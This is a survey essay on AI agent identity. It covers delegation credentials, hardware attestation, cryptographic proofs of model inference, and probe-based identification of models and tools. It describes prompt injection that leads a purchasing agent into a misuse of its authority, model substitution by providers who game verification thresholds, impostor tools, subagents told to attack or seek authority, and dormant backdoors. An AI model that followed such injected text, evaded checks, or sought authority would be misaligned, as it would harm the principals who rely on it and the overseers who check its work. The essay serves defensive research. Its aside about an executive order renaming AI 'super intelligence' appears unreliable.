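# Open research problems in AI agent identity

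## What an agent's identity consists of and what a credential proves

An AI agent is a language model together with its instructions, memory, tools and credentials, set up to take actions such as sending messages, running code or placing orders. Its identity is whatever lets others tell which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. Computer systems have long used passwords and staff accounts to establish this for people, and keys and certificates to establish it for ordinary programs. Neither method fits agents well, because an agent can act on a person's instruction hours later and pass part of the work to other agents that the person has never heard of.

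Suppose an employee lets a purchasing agent spend up to $500 on office supplies. The purchasing agent calls a supplier-search agent to find a seller, and the supplier-search agent calls a payment agent to pay. The employee is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The payment agent has no contact with her. It receives a payment request and a credential, which is data an agent presents to prove a claim about itself or its permissions. The payment agent is a relying party, meaning a service that checks a credential and decides whether to act on it. The supplier-search agent is also a relying party when the purchasing agent calls it.

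Many organisations never give an agent its own credential. In *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite figures that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a program sends with each request. Others lend the agent a human login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as common among both individuals and enterprises. If the employee gave the purchasing agent her password, the supplier would see her logging in, and its records could not distinguish her orders from the agent's.

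### Four things called identity

The question "Which agent placed this order?" has at least four correct answers: the model, the configured agent, the running workload and the delegated authority. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish these four and warn that people who conflate them end up solving the wrong problem.

| Layer | In the purchasing example | What carries it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
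| Model | The trained weights behind the agent | Model card, hash of the weights | Until someone retrains it |
| Configured agent | The model plus its purchasing instructions and tools | Agent card, hash of the system prompt | A session or a task |
| Running workload | The one process now calling the supplier-search agent | SPIFFE certificate or token | Short, with automatic renewal |
| Delegated authority | The employee's permission to spend up to $500 | OAuth access token | As long as the grant |

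The model consists of the weights, which are the numbers that encode what it learned in training, and the architecture that uses them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it can single out one set of weights because it changes if the file changes at all. A model card, in which a developer describes training data, intended uses and test results, cannot single out a set of weights and has no cryptographic tie to the model a server is running. Two companies that run the same weights have the same model in this sense, even if one uses it to buy office supplies and the other to write code.

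A configured agent is that model plus a system prompt (its standing instructions), a persona, a set of tools and some permissions. Under Agent2Agent, a Google protocol for agents that call one another, the operator can publish an agent card, a small file that lists the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The operator may sign the card, which shows who published it, but nobody else vouches for its contents. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at the configured-agent layer, because attackers can steal credentials, abuse tools or use prompt injection without touching the model. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its principal. Otsuka and colleagues give this layer a lifetime of a session or a task, which seems too short for some of its parts. That lifetime suits the agent's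 working memory, but a company might keep the same purchasing instructions and tool list for a year.

The workload is the particular process running on a particular machine. One agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, called instances, and workload identity distinguishes them at the infrastructure level.

Delegated authority differs from the others, as the same review acknowledges, because it concerns what someone has allowed. A model, an agent or a workload can each hold it.

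These layers change independently. If the company swaps the model behind the purchasing agent, the agent's instructions, its certificate name and the employee's grant can all stay the same, and the supplier sees no difference. If the employee withdraws her permission, only the delegated authority ends, and the process keeps running. Prompt injection is worse because it may change the agent's goals while leaving all four carriers intact. The injected text arrives in the material the agent reads and never enters the system prompt, so a hash of the system prompt still matches.

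### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what the caller may do. Humans authenticate with something they are (a fingerprint), have (a phone) or know (a password). A program has no body that exists in only one copy, but it can have a secret key, and the better agent credentials depend on one. Otsuka and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they hold that agents satisfy none of these three conditions.

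Bearer tokens are credentials that work for whoever holds them, and an API key is the crudest kind. NIST points out that these credentials don't prove identity, and that developers often leave them in plain text in configuration files and logs, where any other program or person can find them. Other long-lived bearer tokens can at least carry some limits on their use, but a static API key typically gives access to everything the service offers.

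Proof of possession removes much of that risk. The agent holds a private key, a secret number that it never sends, and uses it to sign each request. The relying party checks the signature with the matching public key, which need not be secret. A thief who copies a signed request from a log gets a signature that is valid only for that message and recipient, and that soon expires.

Most current proposals for agents build on two existing systems. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one application access to her account at another without sharing her password. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives running programs, or workloads, names and short-lived certificates without human involvement. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical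 standards, combines the two. It assumes that an agent is a workload like any other, except that it consults a language model in a loop until the task is done.

### One request from start to finish

Under that draft, with SPIFFE details that Otsuka and colleagues supply, the purchasing agent's call to the supplier-search agent would go roughly like this.

1. The company starts the purchasing agent as a process. SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, looks at the process from outside: the user account it runs under, the hash of its container image (the packaged program), the cloud machine it sits on. If these match what the company registered beforehand, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate that ties a fresh public key to a name, made up of the company's domain and a path such as "purchasing".
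2. The employee states the task, and a planning step turns it into a list of permissions to ask for.
3. The agent sends the employee's browser to the company's authorization server. She logs in, ideally with a passkey or something else that resists phishing, reads what the agent wants and approves it. The server sends a code back to the agent through the browser.
4. The agent redeems the code for an access token, and authenticates with its own certificate while doing so. The token has an entry for the agent (client_id), one for the employee (sub), one for the service that may accept it (aud) and one for the scope, the set of actions a credential permits. Her password has never reached the agent.
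5. The purchasing agent opens an encrypted connection to the supplier-search agent. Both ends present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys, an arrangement called mutual TLS. A proxy along the way would break the arrangement, since the proxy ends one encrypted connection and starts another. In that case the agent signs each request separately, with a proof token that contains the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number, so that the recipient can spot a repeat.
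6. The supplier-search agent checks the signatures, the expiry, the recipient and the scope, applies whatever policy of its own it has, and answers or refuses.

If the two companies use different authorization servers, the agent needs one more exchange. It trades its token for a signed grant and presents the grant to the other company's server, which issues a token that the supplier-search agent will accept.

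An ordinary OAuth scope is a fixed label such as "place orders", so it has no natural place for the $500 limit. NIST mentions a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which was created because such labels were too coarse. The access token from step 4 can also still be a bearer token, even though the agent proved possession of a different key in step 5. To stop a thief from using the token elsewhere, the authorization server has to bind the token itself to a key, as the DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) extension does.

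By the end, the supplier-search agent has established that the caller controls a key that the company's software tied to the name "purchasing" after checking a few properties of the requesting process. It has also established that the company's authorization server recorded a grant from the employee to the calling agent for this service and scope, and that the grant has not expired. All of this is second-hand and only as reliable as the company's issuing software, its registration list and the people who administer them.

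The supplier-search agent cannot tell from these credentials which model picked the items, or under what instructions. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the container and not the content. Attestation, which is signed evidence of what software is running and where, can fill part of this gap, and step 1 already includes a modest version of it. The agent also cannot tell from the credentials whether another copy of the purchasing agent is running somewhere, or whether the employee meant to order forty boxes of toner.

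The draft by Kasselman and colleagues forbids the language model any access to credentials. The surrounding program keeps the keys and does the signing, so text that tricks the model cannot make it disclose them. This rule helps a good deal, but it can give a false sense of safety because the model's output still influences which tool the agent calls. Suppose a seller's web page contains a hidden line telling purchasing agents to order the most expensive chair, and the model follows it. The program will sign that order as it would any other, and every check in step 6 will pass. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider induces a program with legitimate authority to misuse it.

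The payment agent, one call further along, has even less information. The employee's grant to the purchasing agent and the grants that follow form a delegation chain, in which each grant is one hop. Under the rule of attenuation, a hop can narrow the scope but never widen it. The draft advises against forwarding a received token and has the intermediary exchange it for a new one. But according to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard yet lets every service on such a chain verify the route back to the person who started it.

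### What makes a limit hard

A hard boundary is a limit that more engineering within the same approach cannot remove. A limit is not hard merely because removing it would be expensive or because nobody sells a product for it yet. People who call a gap in agent identity "structural" may mean any of four things, and the remedies for these have little in common. The labels that follow are a working convention and do not come from any standard.

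A gap may be a *limit of proof*, meaning that no evidence the relying party could obtain would settle the claim. Whether the purchasing agent's next order will be sensible seems to be an example, because a certificate issued at ten o'clock is evidence only about the agent as it was then. The company can restrict what the agent is able to buy, but this doesn't prove what the agent will choose. Showing that a supposed limit of proof is real requires an impossibility argument whose assumptions hold for actual agents, while a single working protocol would show that the limit doesn't exist.

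Other gaps come from *dependence on a trusted party*. The supplier-search agent can verify a certificate's signature by itself, but it has to trust the issuing company that the certificate belongs to the purchasing agent. Engineers can shift this trust to another party, such as a chip maker, or divide it among several issuers so that one dishonest issuer cannot deceive the agent alone, but they cannot eliminate it. Progress means reducing the number of parties that agents must trust or making it possible for outsiders to detect those parties' lapses.

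Another problem is the *missing common standard*. Two companies may each record spending limits carefully, but in formats that neither can compare with the other's. This problem can be solved, though it can cause years of delay. A published specification would count as progress once independent implementations accept the same good requests and reject the same bad ones.

Last, the obstacle may be a *rule that society has not settled*. Suppose the purchasing agent spends $480, within its scope, on toner for a printer the company does not own. Cryptography cannot determine who should bear the loss. Better records would help a court find the facts, but the court would still need a rule from a statute, a precedent or a contract.

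Only the limit of proof cannot be removed or reduced. Some dependence on a trusted party is unavoidable, but the amount can be reduced. A legislature can settle an unsettled rule, though engineers cannot. Many real gaps will combine these problems.

### Structural gaps or unfinished engineering

Otsuka and colleagues name five gaps: verifying what an agent intends to do, accountability across repeated delegation, the integrity of the agent's identity, opaque and weakly enforced governance, and operational sustainability. They consider all five structural and argue that closing them will take foundational research, because more engineering alone will not be enough. They also argue that relaxing or extending identity systems built for humans will not work for agents.

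One could also argue more narrowly that deep delegation, revocation and Sybil resistance are engineering gaps and that only intent is a hard limit. (In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence or escape its record.) People working on the standards mostly want to build on what exists. Kasselman and colleagues aim not to define any new protocols, and NIST calls existing standards the foundation for future agent protocols, while acknowledging that they will need to evolve.

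Otsuka and colleagues' own evidence does not always support the word "structural". They attribute the trouble with long delegation chains to the lack of a widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable chain, and of a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes from one hop to the next. Both are missing common standards, which do not show a deeper obstacle, though one may exist. On authentication, they rate SPIFFE and its IETF counterpart as available and production-ready, and they report that the payments company Block already runs the full combination with OAuth. Their comparison of humans and agents also applies less widely than they suggest. It counts against SAML, an older login standard that assumes a person at a browser and that they rate as failing outright, but much less against SPIFFE, which was not designed for human users.

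Their argument about container and content is much stronger. None of the six steps above addresses what the model will do next, and a better certificate would not change that. Proponents of the narrower view accept the same point about intent, so the two positions are closer than their labels suggest. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether getting rival companies to adopt one token format counts as "engineering".

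Revocation is largely an engineering problem. If an employee withdraws the permission she gave an agent, Kasselman and colleagues would limit the damage by issuing short-lived credentials and having services notify one another when a session ends or a risk level changes. The agent may keep its access for some minutes, and a careless recipient may ignore the notice, but people know how to work on these defects. Sybil resistance is harder to treat as an engineering problem, because somebody has to vouch that two agents belong to different owners, and better software doesn't remove that dependence on a trusted party.

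The builders' position also has a weakness, because the IETF draft treats the second of the six steps, in which a request like "restock the third floor" becomes a set of permissions, as out of scope. It also excludes the format of the policies that determine what is allowed and the criteria for compliance. That is reasonable for a document about composing standards, but the draft's success at composing them doesn't show whether the same approach will work for the remaining parts. Several of its authors work for firms that sell identity products, including Okta and Ping Identity, which might incline them towards extending existing standards, though that doesn't make them wrong.

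### The state of standards in late 2026

The basic questions were still open in February 2026, when NIST's cybersecurity centre asked the public how AI agents differ from other software agents, how an enterprise might identify them and what metadata that would require. It posed these questions in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026).

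Eight months later, the agency had ten principles, set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Booth wrote the post, dated 27 October, with NIST colleagues Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo and with Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and a log it cannot alter should record its actions.

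For the purchasing agent, the separation between permission and decision matters most. A fixed rule outside the language model blocks spending above $500, whatever the model has read or concluded. NIST's remedy for the confused deputy combines this separation with delegation, least privilege and deterministic access decisions. Together, these would stop the agent from overspending but not from making a bad purchase at $480.

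NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, Biometric Update reports, and it gives its own project the job of closing the gap, through demonstrations and finally a practice guide with worked examples. That fits the view that much of the problem is unfinished engineering, but an agency that plans to close a gap has not thereby shown that the gap can close. (Readers who look for the project may find it under "SI agents", since a September 2026 executive order has federal agencies write "super intelligence" for AI.)

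The IETF draft has advanced through the standards process faster than its content has developed. Kasselman and colleagues posted the first version on 2 March 2026 as an individual submission, which anyone may make and which carries no endorsement. Version 03 followed on 6 July. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the document, and the archive now lists the original as replaced by the group's own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the text is a standard.

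In April, Otsuka and colleagues complained that the draft's security section contained only a note to write one. Version 03 has a two-paragraph section that refers readers to the security advice in the OAuth documents and the other specifications it builds on, but it doesn't describe threats specific to agents. The draft also notes a gap in human approval. The existing protocol for sending a confirmation request to a person's phone assumes that the agent starts the exchange, which suits the purchasing agent before it begins an order but works poorly when confirmation is needed partway through. The WIMSE architecture, on which the draft builds, is also unfinished. API Evangelist, a website that tracks programming-interface standards, counts eight revisions of the architecture since April 2024 and reports that no WIMSE document has yet become an RFC, the form in which the IETF publishes its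 finished specifications.

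## Proving which model and configuration is running

After the six steps in the purchasing example, the supplier-search agent could identify whose software was calling, but not which model was behind the call or what instructions that model had received. Suppose the company tells suppliers that its purchasing agent runs a particular open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 32 billion parameters, under a system prompt that an outside reviewer has read. This declaration might be false for ordinary reasons. To save money, the company may be running a smaller model or a quantised version of the declared one, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Somebody may have edited the prompt and forgotten to update the declaration, or an intruder may have replaced the model.

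The supplier-search agent could ask for a signed report from the hardware, a mathematical proof about the computation, or answers to test questions. Each method requires it to trust different parties and covers different parts of the agent being checked.

### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that protects running code and can attest to what that code is. Intel, AMD and Arm design processors with TEEs. The processor prevents the operating system and the cloud company's management software from reading the memory inside the TEE.

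To attest to a remote party, the processor hashes the code and data that go into the protected area, producing a hash called the measurement. It puts the measurement in a report, adds a random number just sent by the relying party (which stops anyone from passing off an old report as new), and signs the report with a key certified by the chip maker. The relying party checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects from the declared software. A match means that this exact software started inside a genuine chip, provided the signing key is still secret.

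The reference value gets less attention than the signature, though it may be harder to supply. Someone has to make the software build reproducible, publish its hash, and publish a new hash after every update. Without a reference value, the supplier-search agent can tell only whether the company is running the same software today as yesterday.

Whoever builds the system decides what the measurement covers, which is usually the firmware, the operating system and the program that serves the model. That program often loads the weights later, and the attestation report covers them only if the program hashes them and adds the hash. The system prompt and the list of tools must be hashed and added in the same way. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation.

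The report normally leaves out anything that arrives during the work, including the agent's accumulated memory, the documents it retrieves and the output of its tools. The agent receives the web page with the hidden line about the expensive chair after the measurement, so the report stays valid even while the agent follows the injected instruction.

Physical attacks that researchers published in 2025, including WireTap and TEE.fail, undercut Otsuka and colleagues' description of TEEs as protecting code even from the owner of the hardware. With physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment, the researchers defeated memory protection on Intel and AMD processors, and in some cases they recovered keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a report for software that never ran in a protected area, and the relying party's check will pass. Intel and AMD replied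 that such physical attacks lay outside their threat model, but that doesn't help the supplier much, because the company making the claim about its agent may own the server. The supplier now has to trust everyone with physical access to the server, as well as the chip maker's keys.

### A hash in the identity document

A less demanding approach is to write the model's hash into the agent's identity record. In *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) propose giving each agent a decentralised identifier, which is a name tied to keys that the agent or its controller holds, and an attached document. The document or its accompanying credentials would contain a hash of the model's parameters and software version, along with the agent's creator, tools and intended tasks. Otsuka and colleagues interpret the design to mean that any change to the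 model invalidates the identity.

That is true only if somebody recomputes the hash from the weights in use. The supplier-search agent can't do this because it has no access to the server. The company could leave the document untouched and serve a smaller model.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection. It describes the hash in the earlier design as static metadata that depends on an outside issuer, and points out that an attacker who compromises the issuer can get a swapped model certified. But the paper's own framework also registers a model hash, and it omits TEEs for compatibility. The framework would detect a swap by checking whether the agent's runtime behaviour fits the registered model, so the evidence about what is running comes from behaviour. The hash does give everyone an exact name for the declared model, which the stronger methods need.

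### Why re-running the model does not settle it

If the weights are public, the supplier could download them, run the same prompt and compare the results, but this comparison usually fails even when the company is honest.

Sampling is part of the problem. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can give different texts. The provider and the checker can remove this source of variation by agreeing on the random seed.

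The arithmetic is harder to reproduce exactly. Computers store these numbers in floating point, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds up thousands of products for each value, in an order that depends on its software and on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Every later token depends on that choice, so the texts diverge from there.

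Researchers have responded either by making the arithmetic exact or by accepting near-matches.

### Exact proofs and what they cost

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes the exact approach. The provider commits to the weights by publishing one short hash of all of them, which anyone can recompute if the model is open. It then serves an integer version of the model, in which every rounding step has a single correct result and the random seed depends on a number from the client. The prover lays out the intermediate values of the computation, about 600 billion for a 16,384-token sequence, and equations that link each value to the ones before it.

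No verifier could check all these equations individually, so the proof relies on a technique called sumcheck. The prover claims a total for a polynomial summed over every combination of n variables that are each 0 or 1, which makes 2ⁿ terms. In each round, a random number replaces one variable, and the prover's next claim has to be consistent with the last. After n rounds the sum has shrunk to one value at a random point, which the verifier can check. A prover that altered even one step would almost certainly fail there. Solberg's analysis gives an error of 2⁻¹⁰³, under idealised assumptions about the hash function. (A hash function also supplies the random numbers, so the proof can be a file that anyone checks later.)

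The table gives some recent measurements. The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the DeepProve figure from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). The other two come from Solberg, who describes Anthropic's FlashProve as a concurrent system. The hardware differs from row to row, so the times give only orders of magnitude and can't be used to rank the systems.

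| System | Model | What the timing covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens, on 32 CPU threads | 526 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens, on one GPU | About 220 s (computed from 111 tokens per second) |

Older estimates of proving time were much higher. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites 803 seconds for one zkLLM pass through a 13-billion-parameter model and, based on that figure, gives an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. That estimate looks too high because it counts a full pass for every token, while a prover can process all the positions in a finished reply in one pass. Solberg reports that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token, which is only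 possible if one zkLLM pass covers roughly 1,400 to 2,200 tokens.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg prices it at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which is negligible when ordering office chairs but too expensive for a chatbot. The proof is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. *NanoZK* (2026) reduces proofs to about 3.6 KB by proving each half of a layer separately. But for small models, one half still takes about 6.3 seconds to prove, and the other half, attention, takes longer as the model gets wider.

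Integer versions of models also lose some accuracy. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions score within 1.7 points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, so the loss may matter little in practice. But the proof covers the integer model, and a safety evaluation of the 16-bit original doesn't automatically carry over to it.

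Sable is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs reveal some information about the computation. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable only for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights. But Solberg, who is describing a rival system, says its default proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. Solberg adds that the proof doesn't check sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

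Proofs of this kind have an advantage over hardware measurement because they can cover the model's input. Sable's statement includes the prompt, which contains everything the model has read so far, including the standing instructions, the retrieved web page and the output of each tool. The supplier could establish that this model produced this order from exactly this material, but not that the web page was genuine. The supplier would also have to see the material, and the company may prefer to keep its purchasing instructions private.

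### Near-matches and tolerances

*SVIP* (2024) was an earlier attempt to avoid both the extra computation and the change in arithmetic. Its protocol turns the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, into a signal of which model produced the text. A secret is meant to stop the provider from forging that signal. *SVIP* acknowledges that an attacker might reverse-engineer the check or exploit the secret mechanism, so it offers a weaker kind of assurance than a proof does.

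Later work has pursued both approaches. TOPLOC, as Solberg describes it, hashes features of the model's internal values, and a verifier who has the model checks them approximately. *Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs* instead has the provider commit to all the intermediate values and then reveal those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.44 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds to check a zkLLM proof. The method is faster largely because it examines less of the computation, so any single check could miss a small deviation elsewhere.

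A method that accepts near-matches needs a threshold. The method's developers run the genuine model repeatedly, on different machines and under different loads, and record how much its values vary. They set the threshold just above that variation, then test whether it excludes likely substitutes, such as a quantised copy. The threshold must be loose enough to accept honest providers whose GPUs round differently, but tight enough to reject the quantised copy. A provider that knows the threshold can also look for cost-cutting changes that keep the values just within it, and a test against accidental errors won't reveal these.

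*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports one such calibration. The project, by an independent researcher, aims to prove which model, numerical precision, hidden system prompt and amount of reasoning a provider used, without changing how the provider serves the model. Across five models and about 3.8 million checks, it rejected no honest computation. But a single reply can involve a very large number of checks, so even a tiny error rate per check could cause honest replies to be rejected. The absence of false rejections also doesn't show how often the method would accept a cheat, although it passed all 14 of Song's cheating tests. The largest obstacle for now is speed, since proving a test case on a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

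### Identification by answers

The supplier-search agent may get no cooperation from the company at all. It can still send questions and study the replies.

For language models, the basic tool is a two-sample test. The tester collects many answers from the interface and many from a trusted copy of the declared model, then measures how different the two collections are. She shuffles the answers between the collections thousands of times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference that large. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles do, she concludes that the interface serves something other than the declared model. With this threshold, she will wrongly accuse an honest provider about one time in twenty. Because the test compares distributions, it works even when models sample their answers randomly. Model Equality Testing uses this approach, while LLMmap identifies which of several known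 models gave a set of answers.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to an agent's tools, which are also part of its configuration. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which anyone can publish a tool with a description. A malicious publisher can copy a trusted tool's description word for word and attach it to a tool that does something else. Before anyone uses a trusted tool, ProbeID records its responses to up to 512 test inputs, or probes. Later it draws some of these probes at random, sends them to the candidate tools and picks the tool whose responses are closest to the record. If no tool is close enough, or two are about equally close, it picks none.

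Chen and colleagues prove how many probes suffice. Let N be the number of candidates, δ the acceptable chance of error, and γ the margin, meaning how much further from the record every wrong tool is on average than the right one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule finds a correct tool with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of probes m satisfies

m > (2/γ²) · ln(2N/δ).

With ten candidates, a 5% error and a margin of 0.5, that comes to 48 probes. Increasing the candidates to a hundred raises it only to 67, but keeping ten candidates and reducing the margin to 0.1 raises it to about 1,200. Impostors that are hard to distinguish from the claimed model are therefore a much more serious problem than large numbers of impostors.

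The threshold for "close enough" follows from the same mathematics. It is the genuine tool's distance from its own record, plus √(ln(2N/δ)/2m) to allow for sampling error, where N is the number of candidates, δ is the error probability and m is the number of probes. For one candidate and a 5% error probability, the allowance is 0.17 with 64 probes and 0.06 with 512.

Chen and colleagues replaced ten tools with altered versions. For eight of them, at least some probes could expose the change. A test for exact equality accepted these eight replacements 15.4% of the time with 8 probes, 0.6% with 32, and never with 64 or more. A more forgiving test, which scores partial differences, needed 512 probes to reject them all. Neither test rejected a genuine tool. The other two replacements passed regardless of the number of probes, because no recorded probe tested the altered behaviour. When the researchers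 ran an agent on 16 tasks with altered tools, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks with corrupted data from 15 to 9, and those two tools caused all the remaining corruption. The agent's task success score was perfect whether or not the data was corrupted.

In a further study, a tool that misbehaved on one input in twenty also escaped detection in 14 of 22 cases, because misbehaving that rarely makes a difference of at most 0.05, which is within the allowance of 0.06.

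The probes also need to be secret. If an impostor answers correctly on 95% of inputs, 64 random probes have a 96% chance of including at least one it gets wrong, but an impostor that knows the probes can answer all of them correctly. A language model provider could similarly recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model. A changed system prompt is even harder to detect. For example, general test questions will never trigger an instruction to favour one seller only on orders above $400.

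Chen and colleagues also found that 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses over eleven weeks although their version numbers stayed the same. Three were weather tools with updated content, and three had picked up a new version of a library when reinstalled. None of these changes was evidence of malice, but a hash of the agent's tool list wouldn't have revealed any of them.

### When agents choose other agents by name

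In many systems, nobody checks which model an agent is running, and a language model just reads the agent's label. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied orchestrators, agents that assign work to other agents, called subagents. They built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator had four subagents. Three served the user, and one had private instructions to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek authority. The researchers could make a subagent appear to be a different model.

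The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly showed which subagents came from its own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The share of tasks in which that response determined what was done rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. Mao and colleagues attribute such shifts to the label alone. But in the paired examples they print, the models behind the labels changed too, so some of the difference may have another cause.

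When Mao and colleagues added proof that the labels were genuine, the harm score rose in all three software environments they tested, from 17.6 to 24.1 in the worst case. They suggest that attestation makes a risky subagent's label more credible. Hiding the labels worked better on most measures, although the harm score still rose slightly in two of the environments. Because the tests used only one orchestrator model, these figures are little more than a warning.

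The subagent was the model it claimed to be, but the danger came from its instructions, which the attested label did not cover.

Mao and colleagues propose tying authority to evidence by requiring the orchestrator to complete a check before it lets any subagent change anything. The check improved six of eight measures in two environments but only two of eight in the third, where the orchestrator rarely received a safer response to compare. It also raised the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds in one environment. The source of a correction seems to matter too. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from a subagent of its own model family, compared with 3.3% when it came from another family.

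### What kind of limit this is, and what would move it

It is generally possible to prove which model and prompt produced an answer, and Sable does so for an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Hardware attestation needs much less computation but requires trusting the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the server. Agents also lack published reference values, which is a gap in common standards. Only identifying a model by its answers has a hard limit, because no finite set of probes can rule out a difference that none of them tests.

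Attestation should cover the whole configuration. The serving program could keep a running hash that starts with the weights, the prompt and the tool definitions, and add every retrieved document and tool response as it arrives. The supplier would then receive a signed record of what the model had read before it placed the order. The company could keep its prompt private by proving that the prompt is on a list of reviewed prompts without revealing it. It would be progress if two independent implementations detected every changed prompt, tool definition and memory entry in a shared test set. The record would still not show how the agent behaves afterwards, and tying the record to one running copy requires keys held in the hardware.

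Verification methods that tolerate nondeterminism still lack error rates per reply. Developers should report how often their method rejects an honest provider on unfamiliar hardware, and how often it accepts a cheaper model from a provider that knows the threshold and is trying to stay under it. Routine checking would be realistic if both rates were low for a model as large as those companies deploy, and if checking cost a small fraction of what inference costs.

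Random audits could make exact proofs practical sooner. Suppose the provider serves the integer model and signs a commitment to each reply before learning which replies it must prove. If an auditor randomly picks one reply in a hundred, the proofs add about 41% to 50% to the cost of inference on average, and a provider that substitutes a smaller model has a 95% chance of being audited within 300 replies.

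The same audits would reduce reliance on a single hardware vendor, because the mathematics doesn't depend on any chip maker's key. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a system that lets protected areas on Intel and AMD chips verify each other. This helps agents on different hardware cooperate, but a relying party that accepts a report from either vendor is only as safe as the weaker one. Requiring reports from both would be stronger if the two failed independently, but the 2025 attacks worked against both. A more convincing test would be to give an attacker full physical control of one vendor's server and check whether the relying party still accepts a false claim about the model.

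## Whether identity can vouch for behaviour

Suppose the supplier-search agent knows for certain which model, system prompt and tools are behind a request. The supplier still has to decide whether to reserve stock and ship on credit, and that depends on what the purchasing agent will do next. The argument that the agent's identity cannot settle this has three premises:

1. An agent's behaviour depends on its context, which is everything the model has read up to that point.
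2. Tests at enrolment, when the company registers the agent and issues its first credentials, cover only a sample of possible contexts.
3. This sample does not represent the contexts that arise later, or the ones that attackers construct.

If all three hold, the supplier could know exactly which agent it is dealing with, and that the agent had passed every test, and still not know how it will handle the next order. Otsuka and colleagues accept this conclusion when they call any assessment at enrolment inherently incomplete.

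### How far the premises hold

An agent has to respond to what it reads to be useful, so its behaviour depends on context. But some facts about an agent can hold in every context, such as a $500 limit enforced by a rule outside the model. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) presents AgentBound, a system based on this idea. The agent's owner signs a versioned policy, the system enforces it where the agent's actions take effect, and signed receipts record the decisions. An identity tied to such a policy can vouch for what the agent won't do, but not for the choices the policy leaves open.

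Tests at enrolment also cover only a sample of the inputs an agent could receive. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Testers might be able to try every input if an agent read only a short form with fixed options, but most companies want agents because they can read free text. A sample can still support firm conclusions if testers draw it from the same population as the later contexts.

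That condition may hold reasonably well for ordinary later contexts. Office-supply orders in November look much like those in October, at least until the company adds a tool or a new kind of seller appears. The condition fails for hostile contexts, which an attacker chooses because the tests missed them. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant in the model until triggered. That finding seems slightly too strong, since Chu also lists BackdoorLLM, a benchmark covering eight ways to plant a trigger in a language model. Still, an agent could pass the usual tests even if nobody had checked for a poisoned memory entry that takes effect weeks later.

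### What a clean test record is worth

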